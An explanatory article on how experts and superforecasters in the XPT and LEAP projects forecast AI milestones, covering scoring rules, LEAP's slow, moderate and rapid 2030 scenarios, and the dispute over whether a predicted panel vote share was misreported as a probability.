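# Expert and superforecaster predictions of near-term AI milestones, and how scenario descriptions affect them

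## Who the forecasters are and how their forecasts are scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) milestones are numerical predictions of what AI systems will achieve and by when. A milestone can be a single result, such as a score on a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It can also be a situation that takes a paragraph or a page to describe, such as a world in which AI runs research projects on its own. Policymakers routinely ask experts for such predictions. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how accurate these predictions are by recording probabilities and comparing them with what happens.

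Much of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place in 2022. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. In each project, experts and superforecasters were asked the same questions. FRI chose the experts for their knowledge of a subject, while the superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts.

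### Superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament in which participants put probabilities on geopolitical events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored it in the early 2010s. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced LEAP, describes two ways to earn the label. Some forecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of ACE. Others built a highly accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator, Good Judgment Inc., adds the site's best performers to the pool of superforecasters. Most superforecasters qualified through ACE.

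A forecaster can finish in the top 2% of a tournament by luck, so a single good year is weak evidence of skill. Barbara Mellers and colleagues followed the top 2%, known as superforecasters, through several years of geopolitical questions and found that they stayed accurate. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back toward the average, so the label reflects some skill.

That is evidence of real skill at forecasting world affairs, mostly on questions that resolved quickly. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the XPT's results on biological risks with FRI, says it is an open question whether the skill carries over to events decades away. Forecasters also didn't have to know machine learning to qualify.

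In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains how he forecasts the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide. He starts with the question's wording and checks whether the industry's definition of a self-driving car is likely to change before the question closes. He then takes the share at the end of 2024, 0.27%, and applies the recent growth rate, roughly a doubling every year. His central forecasts are therefore 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after six. Finally, he does a "pre-mortem", in which he imagines that he turned out wrong and asks why. Tesla might have switched a whole existing fleet to driverless service under lax regulation, or an accident might have brought a regulatory backlash. This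 method requires almost no knowledge of how neural networks work, but it depends on the recent growth rate being a decent guide to the next few years.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Its 172 questions covered nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate and AI, with horizons ranging from two years to the end of the century.

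FRI recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc. It found the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general, so in its analyses FRI distinguishes "domain experts", who answer questions in their own field, from the rest.

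Williams says the sample was not representative. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts already worried about catastrophe had more reason to sign up.

Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then grouped them into teams, which compared and debated their forecasts and used a shared wiki to set out the best case for the team's median and for higher and lower values. The organisers offered each person between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over three to four months. Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it, the bonus scheme in FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* rewarded people who wrote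 persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

The work was hard, and many experts dropped out. One reader of that announcement put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Williams's counts for the survey on pathogens are similar, with 73 of 89 superforecasters but only 7 of 14 biorisk experts completing the closing round. A participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users. The final expert figures therefore come from a small group that was unusually willing to keep going.

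### The panel since 2025

LEAP is a repeated survey of people a policymaker might plausibly call for advice. Over its first three rounds, or "waves", 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. Twelve had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Murphy and colleagues built a separate invitation list for each field. They chose computer scientists by citations or top-rated conference papers, and economists by citations, attendance at conferences on AI or membership of a standing panel of US economists. Industry invitees had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies. For policy, the researchers picked five research staff at random from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them. Anyone invited could also nominate others, and the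 researchers asked for two people the nominator expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. These nominations led to another 172 invitations. FRI also invited 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 took part, and about 1,400 members of the public joined from an online research platform.

| Group | Members | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
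| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| General public | about 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

At those rates, the median expert earns about $227 an hour and the median superforecaster about $56, not counting prizes for accurate forecasts and good written rationales. About 47% of the superforecasters' rationales are longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The two groups therefore differ in effort as well as background, and either could contribute to their disagreements.

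Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the full industry list completed a survey, about 3%, as did 96 of 881 in policy, or 11%. Respondents also differed from the people invited. About 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, twice the share among invitees, and only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by "raking", a standard method in opinion polling that gives some respondents more weight and others less until the sample resembles the invitation pool in age, experience, employer and several other traits. The headline results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but raking can only balance recorded traits, so it would not reveal whether laboratory staff who took part think differently from colleagues who declined.

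Each survey has five or six questions. Attrition has been milder than in the XPT, though expert completions fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the second wave. LEAP planned to survey the panel every month, and by June 2026 it had reached its eighth wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that wave was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, which allowed LEAP to compare people's forecasts with their own earlier ones for the first time.

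### Quantiles, medians and means

Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Many others concern a quantity, and for these LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For example, a forecaster who answers 40, 60 and 90 millimetres for a town's rainfall next month sees a 25% chance of less than 40, a 50% chance of less than 60, and a 25% chance of more than 90, which leaves a 50% chance of between 40 and 90. If she were less sure, she would spread the three numbers further apart.

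Murphy and colleagues summarise a group by reporting the median of its members' 50th-percentile forecasts. "The median expert predicts 18%" is shorthand for this, and the median expert may be a different person on each question. Extreme answers have little effect on a median, so a panelist who writes 900 millimetres moves the group's figure no more than one who writes 100. Pooling forecasts also tends to improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that the median forecast in the XPT beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

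A median doesn't show the spread of the forecasts, which can come from disagreement between forecasters and from each forecaster's own uncertainty. To separate the two, the LEAP researchers fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers, blend the curves, and split the variance of the blend. Across the quantity questions in the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and experts' own uncertainty for 49%.

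LEAP switches from the median to the mean for two questions in which panelists divide 100% among several categories, because the medians may not add up to 100%. One of these questions offers slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress by 2030. Suppose three people split 100% among three scenarios as 70, 20 and 10; 20, 70 and 10; and 20, 20 and 60. The medians are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to only 50. The means are about 36.7, 36.7 and 26.7, which add up to 100, apart from rounding. However, one high forecast can raise the mean for an unlikely-sounding scenario well above what most of the group believes. In this example, the third scenario gets nearly 27% although two of the three people gave it 10%.

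### Resolution

Resolution means deciding, under rules fixed in advance, what the true answer to a question was. "Will it rain in Oxford on Saturday?" is ambiguous because a shower could fall on the north of the city and miss the south. To be scorable, the question must specify a weather station and the minimum reading that counts as rain.

Fine print like this can strongly affect a forecast. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mayland read the institute's rules and found that it recognises a solution only after at least two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in late 2026 could therefore not count before late 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 2% because hardly any proof could meet the deadline,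 however good AI became.

LEAP resolves questions from published data or commissioned expert judgment where it can. Otherwise, the panelists themselves will estimate the true value when the date arrives. Despite careful drafting, the researchers had to drop a question about AI use in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

### The Brier score and calibration

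LEAP scores probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it rains and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

Because the score squares the error, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but states *p*, her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*², which simplifies to (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest, and therefore best, only at *p* = 0.7. Stating 0.9 raises her expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as stating 0.5. Statisticians call a scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way "proper".

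Quantile forecasts need a different scoring rule, which penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. At the 25th percentile, an overestimate is penalised three times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. If the rainfall forecaster gives 40 millimetres as her 25th percentile, she loses 7.5 points if 30 millimetres fall and 2.5 if 50 fall. She should think rainfall is three times as likely to be above her 25th percentile as below it, which exactly offsets the heavier penalty for overestimating, so she does best by giving her true 25th percentile. Prizes can undermine these incentives. Murphy and colleagues warn that a large reward for the top few performers makes it worth gambling on extreme answers.

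Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anybody can score well on an easy question, such as whether it will rain in the Sahara tomorrow, so LEAP adjusts scores for difficulty before awarding prizes.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 20% if it rains on one in five of the days when she gave a 20% chance of rain. The equivalent test for quantiles is whether a quarter of outcomes fall below her 25th percentiles and half fall between her 25th and 75th.

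A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Suppose it rains in a town on 20 of every 100 days. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain every morning. He is perfectly calibrated and his Brier score averages 0.16, but his forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster says 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. She says 5% on the other 80, and it rains on 4. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is better, at 0.07, because she can tell wet and dry days apart.

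Testing calibration requires many resolved questions. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten independent events a 20% chance each will see none of them happen about 11% of the time, and four or more happen about 12% of the time. Few AI forecasting questions have resolved. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and only some of those concerned AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

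## What the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP gave forecasters three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each is four paragraphs long. Forecasters predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would pick each description in December 2030 as the best match for AI progress up to then. The answers became one of the project's headline results.

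In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reused the descriptions almost word for word in a survey about growth and jobs. They name five things the descriptions track: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (how far AI can carry out a task on its own) and robotics.

### The descriptions by domain

Murphy and colleagues print the full text in an appendix. In condensed form:

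| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants make fast but incremental advances, for instance in solar cells | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and produce, for instance, tailor-made cancer cures |
| Freelance software | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
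| Customer service and office work | AI helps a human team resolve most complaints | A company could replace nearly all its customer service staff, and executives can hand over projects lasting several days | No human does better in customer service, paralegal or administrative work, and AI can run a company as well as a very good chief executive |
| Writing and music | Respectable short stories; a three-minute song as good as a major label's | A full-length novel that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing; a song as good as a label's best | A novel of Pulitzer standard and an album of Grammy-winning standard |
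| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | In some homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help | They do this in any US home, unaided, as fast and reliably as most people | They do it in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing too |

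The steps between scenarios are large. In software, the job lengthens from eight hours in the slow scenario to five working days (about 40 hours) in the moderate one, and the share of jobs AI can do rises from half to almost all. The rapid scenario compares AI with every living freelancer, so a single programmer who reliably beat it would make the clause false.

For cars, LEAP uses a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 5 car can drive itself wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. A Level 4 car also needs no driver, but it works only within limits, such as a particular city or mild weather. Level 5 cars exist in the moderate scenario but not in the slow one. The rapid scenario describes cars as 99.9% safer, which would mean roughly one crash for every thousand that human drivers have over the same distance.

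The slow scenario describes limits on AI as well as abilities. AI writes good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. Cars improve, but none reaches Level 5 autonomy. The world could therefore fail to match the scenario either because AI falls short of the listed abilities or because it exceeds the limits.

### What counts as having a capability

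Forecasters had to judge what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could all keep a capability out of use. If an AI system could run a call centre well but the law required human staff, the moderate scenario's customer service clause would still hold. This makes some clauses hard to check, because statistics on employment or AI use can't settle them.

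The capability's computing cost must also not exceed the salary of a suitable human professional in 2025 "using the same amount of time". If a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and takes eight hours to close a small firm's accounts, the natural reading allows an AI system up to $240 of computing for the same job. But software might finish in ten minutes, for which the bookkeeper would earn $5. A literal reading would disqualify a system that did the job in that time for $20, even though it would save the firm $220. Most forecasters probably took the natural reading. The condition covers only computing, so it doesn't limit the price of a robot's arms or a car's sensors.

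Finally, the capability has to be reliable. The standard depends on the context, but typically the system must be at least as dependable as people who did the same work professionally in 2025. A robot that loads a dishwasher in a promotional video but breaks a plate on every third attempt would not normally qualify. Some clauses require less. In the slow scenario, AI needs to handle only half of the eight-hour software jobs, and the household robots may need occasional help. Presumably these specific clauses override the general rule.

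The instructions allow for uneven progress. Panelists choose the scenario that fits best "in sum", but the instructions don't specify how many clauses must hold or how much each one counts. If AI writes prize-winning novels in 2030 but robots still can't load a dishwasher unaided, each panelist will have to decide how much the robots' failure matters. Karger and colleagues recognised that people might weigh the domains differently, and asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five indicators according to which would have the biggest economic impact if it alone advanced.

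Because panelists choose the best match, the slow and rapid scenarios also cover outcomes more extreme than those they describe. Slow would be the closest match even if AI stopped improving altogether, and rapid would be the closest even if AI far surpassed everything in its description.

### What the forecasters predicted

On average, experts predicted that 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one, which leaves about 49% for moderate. These are predicted shares of a future vote, so they may differ from the probability of each scenario. Superforecasters and the public also gave the moderate scenario the largest share. Murphy and colleagues found that the groups differed mainly in the share they gave to the rapid scenario.

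| Group | Mean share for rapid | Middle half of answers | Top tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5% to 19% | 35% or more |
| Experts | 23% | 10% to 30% | 50% or more |
| General public | 26% | 12% to 35% | 50% or more |

On most LEAP questions the public expects less progress than the experts do, so this is an unusual result.

In their written rationales, forecasters interpreted the same scenario descriptions very differently. One, writing in 2025, thought the moderate scenario was "completely achievable even today" if companies properly integrated the latest technology, but was less sure about the robots. Another thought that meeting any of the moderate criteria would take a "massive paradigm shift". Robotics was the limitation forecasters agreed on most. A third forecaster expected rapid progress in most domains but only moderate progress in robotics, and so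 had to decide which scenario fitted better overall.

Forecasters also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. One panelist reasoned that if the trend in time horizons continued, by 2030 AI would be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months, and thought this mostly looked like the moderate scenario. Another made almost the same projection and cited it in support of the rapid scenario. The two seem to have expected similar progress in software but disagreed about which scenario description it matched.

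### The dispute over the slow scenario

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to calling the slow scenario slow, because she considered it "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In her reading, AI in this scenario largely automates several kinds of labour, including research assistance, software engineering, customer service, fiction and music. Yet it is the lowest option, and forecasters could not answer "none of these".

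Bouchard would have made the lowest option a world in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031, or improves only modestly. She worried that a high starting point would pull people's answers upward, an effect psychologists call anchoring. She also objected that FRI reported the results as plain probabilities of each scenario, leaving out the words "best matching".

Bouchard later commented on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), a pseudonymous blogger's critique of the same question. She put the chance that AI would gain the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at significantly less than 0.1%, citing two forecasts about household robots. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst whom she described as extremely optimistic about robotics,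 expected humanoid robots for household chores in about 2035.

Those dates suggest that the slow scenario's robots are not certain to arrive, but both forecasts concern more capable machines than the scenario requires. Its robots only have to work in some modern homes, and they can be slower than people and rely on a predictable layout and occasional human guidance. Robots are also only one part of the description, so doubts about them can't justify a figure below 0.1% for the software or the short stories.

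Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI and disclosed this, defended the question in the discussion under Bouchard's post. He thought most of the slow scenario's capabilities were "pretty close to what we already have in 2025". He understood the scenario to mean that AI would do some of the tasks in these jobs without fully replacing the workers. He also argued that anyone who expected less progress could still choose slow as the best match, but conceded that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

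Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, also replied, though not officially for FRI. He agreed with Tereick that "best matching" covers outcomes below slow and above rapid, and he believed the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. He wrote that the question was never meant to capture the extremes and that he wouldn't use it to form a view about them. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range, including one on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, from windshield wipers to the rise of humans. Murphy accepted that FRI should have included the "best matching" qualification when it reported the results, and promised to add it.

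Murphy replied that some people took the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Another commenter found this hard to believe, because the slow scenario requires AI to do half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. They suggested defining slow as no significant improvement on 2025 and asking separately how good AI already was. Murphy said his team had tested a version with a section on current capabilities. But longer surveys tire people, and tired people give worse answers.

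FRI's summaries are closer to Tereick's reading than to Bouchard's. In the LEAP paper's executive summary, Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". FRI's announcement of the first results, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), describes it as a world where AI is a useful assisting technology but "falls short of transformative impact". That description is a little misleading, because impact depends partly on adoption, which forecasters were told in the question to leave aside.

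METR's measurements offer a rough test of these readings. Karger and colleagues cite METR's finding that in August 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes. The slow scenario requires AI to handle half of the jobs that take eight hours, about three and a half times as long. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, but it suggests that AI had not yet reached the slow scenario in software, and that "plateau" understates the improvement required.

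But time horizons were growing fast, by roughly four- to tenfold a year according to one LEAP forecaster. Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Even at the lower rate, AI would close the gap in about 11 months. So in software, the slow scenario described less than a year of further progress at the existing pace, followed by more than four years of very little. Forecasters who expected the trend to continue could reasonably call that slow, but it was a substantial advance to those who expected the trend to break immediately.

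### How AI in late 2026 compares

Four years before the panel votes, AI's progress is very uneven across the domains.

| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Surpassed in mathematics | Not shown in laboratory science | Not reached in laboratory science |
| Freelance software | Reached | Not shown | Not reached |
| Customer service and office work | Probably reached | Unclear | Not shown |
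| Writing and music | Probably reached | Unclear | Not shown |
| Driving | Fits | Not reached | Not reached |
| Household robots | Unclear | Not reached | Not reached |

In research, AI has exceeded the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems. During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This begins to resemble the rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But mathematics doesn't require laboratories, while the rapid scenario's examples are new energy-storage materials and cancer cures, which have to work in the physical world. AI has not yet produced results like those on its own.

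In software, AI has reached the slow scenario. In May 2026, while LEAP's eighth wave was still open, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes. The slow scenario requires only about 50% success, though on longer tasks. Models have since improved, and the strongest now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

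The moderate scenario is much more demanding because AI must complete "almost all" jobs of up to five days, which leaves little room for failure. In May, the Mythos preview still failed one in five tasks of about three hours. If the 80% time horizon kept growing four- to tenfold a year, it would reach 40 hours, or five working days, between mid-2027 and early 2028. Even then, AI would fail one in five tasks of that length. Real clients also give vaguer instructions than benchmarks do, and they change their minds. But there would still be nearly three years left before the vote.

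The panel expected slower growth. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% probability that a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same probability for 2028. Taken literally, the experts' forecast puts AI's software abilities in 2030 only somewhat beyond the slow scenario. Yet in 2025 they had predicted that the moderate scenario, which includes five-day jobs, would get the most votes. They had since raised their forecasts of AI's overall impact, so growing pessimism doesn't explain the mismatch. Perhaps they expected other domains to make up for software, or perhaps they never read the moderate scenario literally.

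It is harder to tell which scenario fits AI's performance in customer service and office work. AI can plausibly help a support team resolve most complaints, as in the slow scenario. In the moderate scenario, a company that wanted to replace nearly all of its support staff could "probably get away with it", as long as its customers didn't object to AI on principle. The only direct test is for a company to try it, and a failure might be due to poor planning or hostile customers rather than a lack of capability. The rapid scenario's claim that no paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI would need evidence about the best people in each job, not just average performance.

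The evidence on creative work comes mostly from before the survey. Karger and colleagues gave their respondents a short quiz about existing AI, and two of the answers cover it. One came from an October 2024 test in which about 11,000 people tried to tell human art from AI images. The median participant got 60% right, when guessing would have given 50%. The organisers had picked the images for quality and left out any with obvious signs of their origin, so the result makes AI look somewhat better than it is. The other answer came from a review of studies published between January 2022 and January 2025, which found no significant difference in creativity between ideas from AI models and ideas from people.

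Neither result involves songs or stories, but they make it likely that the slow scenario's modest creative standard was already within reach when LEAP began. Judging whether AI has met the higher standards will be a matter of taste. A panelist in 2030 can check whether a car is Level 5, but even prize juries argue about whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer.

Driving still fits the slow scenario. Waymo, which runs most US robotaxis, was already operating at Level 4 in April 2025, when it reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Its cars are still at Level 4 in late 2026. They carry passengers without a driver, but only in certain cities and on certain roads. The moderate and rapid scenarios both require Level 5. To reach it, Waymo would have to remove the restrictions on where and when its cars can drive, not just provide more rides.

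Household robots may not have reached even the slow scenario. Companies have filmed robots loading dishwashers, but the videos don't show how often the robots fail or how much operators help them. A generous judge might accept that some robots can do this slowly in a few suitable homes. No robot is known to meet the moderate standard of entering any US home and doing the dishes unaided, as quickly and reliably as most people.

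Bouchard's estimate of less than 0.1% now looks much too low for most of the slow scenario. AI has met the scenario's standard for software and exceeded the limits it described for research, both four years early. Only its predictions about robots clearly remain in doubt. People who thought in mid-2025 that AI had already achieved the slow scenario were premature, but right that it was close.

Her separate complaint about the missing option still stands. In 2025, a forecaster who expected AI to stall and one who expected it to do everything in the slow description would both have given the slow scenario a high share. Nobody can now separate these two views within the experts' 28%, although one was much further from what happened.

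The unevenness also makes "best matching" harder to apply than it may have seemed in 2025. If the panel voted today, two members could agree on every fact about AI and still vote differently. One who gave every domain equal weight might well choose slow, because of the cars and the robots, while one who thought research mattered most could point to the new proofs and choose moderate, or even rapid. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI's capabilities in 2030 and disagreement among experts looking at the same capabilities.

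## Asking forecasters to predict a future panel's vote

In LEAP's scenario question, forecasters predict what share of a panel will choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who answered 23% for the rapid scenario was predicting that 23 of every 100 panelists would choose it, rather than giving the scenario a 23% chance of happening. But in *Introducing LEAP*, FRI reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

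Bouchard compared this to misreading an election forecast. A model that predicts Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote might give him a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of winning the election, so readers can't work out his chance of winning from the predicted vote share alone.

### Three questions about rapid progress

In the critique that persuaded FRI to change its wording, titotal distinguishes the question LEAP asked from two others that readers could confuse with it. The answers can differ even if a forecaster reasons perfectly. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% probability. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some panelists are easily impressed or read the description loosely.

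| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How probable is rapid progress by the end of 2030? | 23% |
| How probable is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

To predict the percentage, she averages the two possible votes, weighted by how likely each is. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that says "rapid" when it is true and *b* is the share that says so when it is false, the expected share is

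*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

With her numbers, this is 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 0.35. Nearly half of that comes from people who would choose "rapid" even if rapid progress hadn't happened. For a very likely event, the expected vote share is lower than the event's probability. If she gave rapid progress a 90% probability, she should expect only 78.5% of the panel to choose it, because some panelists would fail to recognise it.

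Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice stays at 23% because scattered mistakes by individual panelists don't change the winner. With three options, a scenario wins with 85% of the vote and can't win with 20%. The probability changes only if she thinks the panel as a whole might choose the wrong scenario. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The probability that "rapid" wins is then 36%, again well above the 23% probability of rapid progress.

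### The best answer under different scoring rules

The forecaster in the table expects the vote for "rapid" to be either 85% or 20%, so she is almost certain it won't be 35%. Whether she should still answer 35% depends on how LEAP scores her.

According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. A forecaster might expect a 77% chance that 20% of the panel will vote yes and a 23% chance that 85% will. If she answers 20%, she will probably be exactly right, but the 23% chance of missing by 65 points makes her average squared error about 972. If she answers 35%, she will miss by either 15 or 50 points, but her average squared error falls to about 748. The best answer under squared error is the mean of what she expects, which here is 35%.

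If LEAP scored forecasts by absolute error, the size of the miss, her best answer would be 20%. Her average miss would be about 15 points, compared with 23 if she answered 35%. The median gives the smallest average miss, and here it is 20% because that outcome has more than half of the probability.

The scoring rule also settles a question that Bouchard raised in her exchange with FRI. She imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. They will nearly all agree, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard thought that someone who gave an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is right under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. When everybody can recognise the event, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the expected share equals the probability.

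AI scenarios are much harder to recognise than eruptions, and titotal doubts that many respondents worked out an optimal strategy in the middle of a long survey.

### What a 23% vote share implies

Rearranging the formula gives the probability of rapid progress that a literal answer implies:

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The result depends heavily on how reliable the forecaster expects the panel to be. Here it is for the experts' average of 23% and the superforecasters' average of 14%:

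| Say "rapid" if true | Say "rapid" if false | Probability implied by 23% | Probability implied by 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 14% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% | none possible |

If 20% of panelists will choose "rapid" whether or not it happens, the expected share of votes for "rapid" can't be below 20%. So titotal's example values can't explain the average superforecaster's answer of 14%, or the answers of the quarter of experts who said 10% or less. Those forecasters must have expected fewer mistaken votes, or they were answering a different question.

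These figures are rough, partly because a group's average combines forecasters with different views of the panel. The formula also treats everything short of rapid progress as one outcome, though more panelists would presumably vote "rapid" in a world that just missed the description than in one where AI had stagnated. Still, the experts' 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI, and LEAP didn't collect the information needed to tell them apart.

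### Evidence that people misread the question

FRI mixed up the three questions in its own report. The main text described the results as the probability of rapid progress, while a footnote described them as the probability of what panelists would choose. The questionnaire asked for a percentage of panelists. As titotal argues, if FRI confused these, many respondents probably did too.

At least one forecaster misread the results. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in LEAP, had urged Bouchard to take the survey seriously, but later admitted that he had mistaken the predicted vote share for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. He considered his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful, and largely withdrew his claim that the survey should change her mind.

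The layout can't have helped. The scenarios take up most of the question's three and a half pages, and there is no reminder at the end of what to estimate. LEAP also put the question to members of the public, many of whom had presumably never seen one of this kind.

None of this shows how many people misread the question. If nearly everyone gave their own probability of rapid progress, FRI's original summary happened to be accurate. If most people answered the question as written, the summary probably overstated how likely they thought rapid progress was. Most likely, some people did each, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

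Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025, and titotal then discussed it with FRI. By 2 December, FRI had changed its paper and its launch post. In the revised paper, 23% is the share of the panel that experts, on average, expect to pick the rapid scenario as the best match. This wording describes the question correctly, but it can't fix any answers from people who misunderstood the question.

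### FRI's defence

The main argument for the vote-share question is that forecasts can eventually be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was moderate or rapid, so they might never agree on whether a forecast of "rapid progress" was right. The vote will have an exact result, which lets LEAP compare the accuracy of different groups and pay for good forecasts. In his reply to Bouchard, Connacher Murphy acknowledged that some people find this method unintuitive and that others might care less about incentives.

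FRI also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on LEAP, gave titotal the example of a panelist called Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is uninformative, but his prediction of his colleagues' verdicts could still be useful, and researchers can reward him for its accuracy.

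A commenter on titotal's post suggested that this format may also help respondents who are reluctant to state an unpopular opinion as their own, which is why survey designers often ask what other people think.

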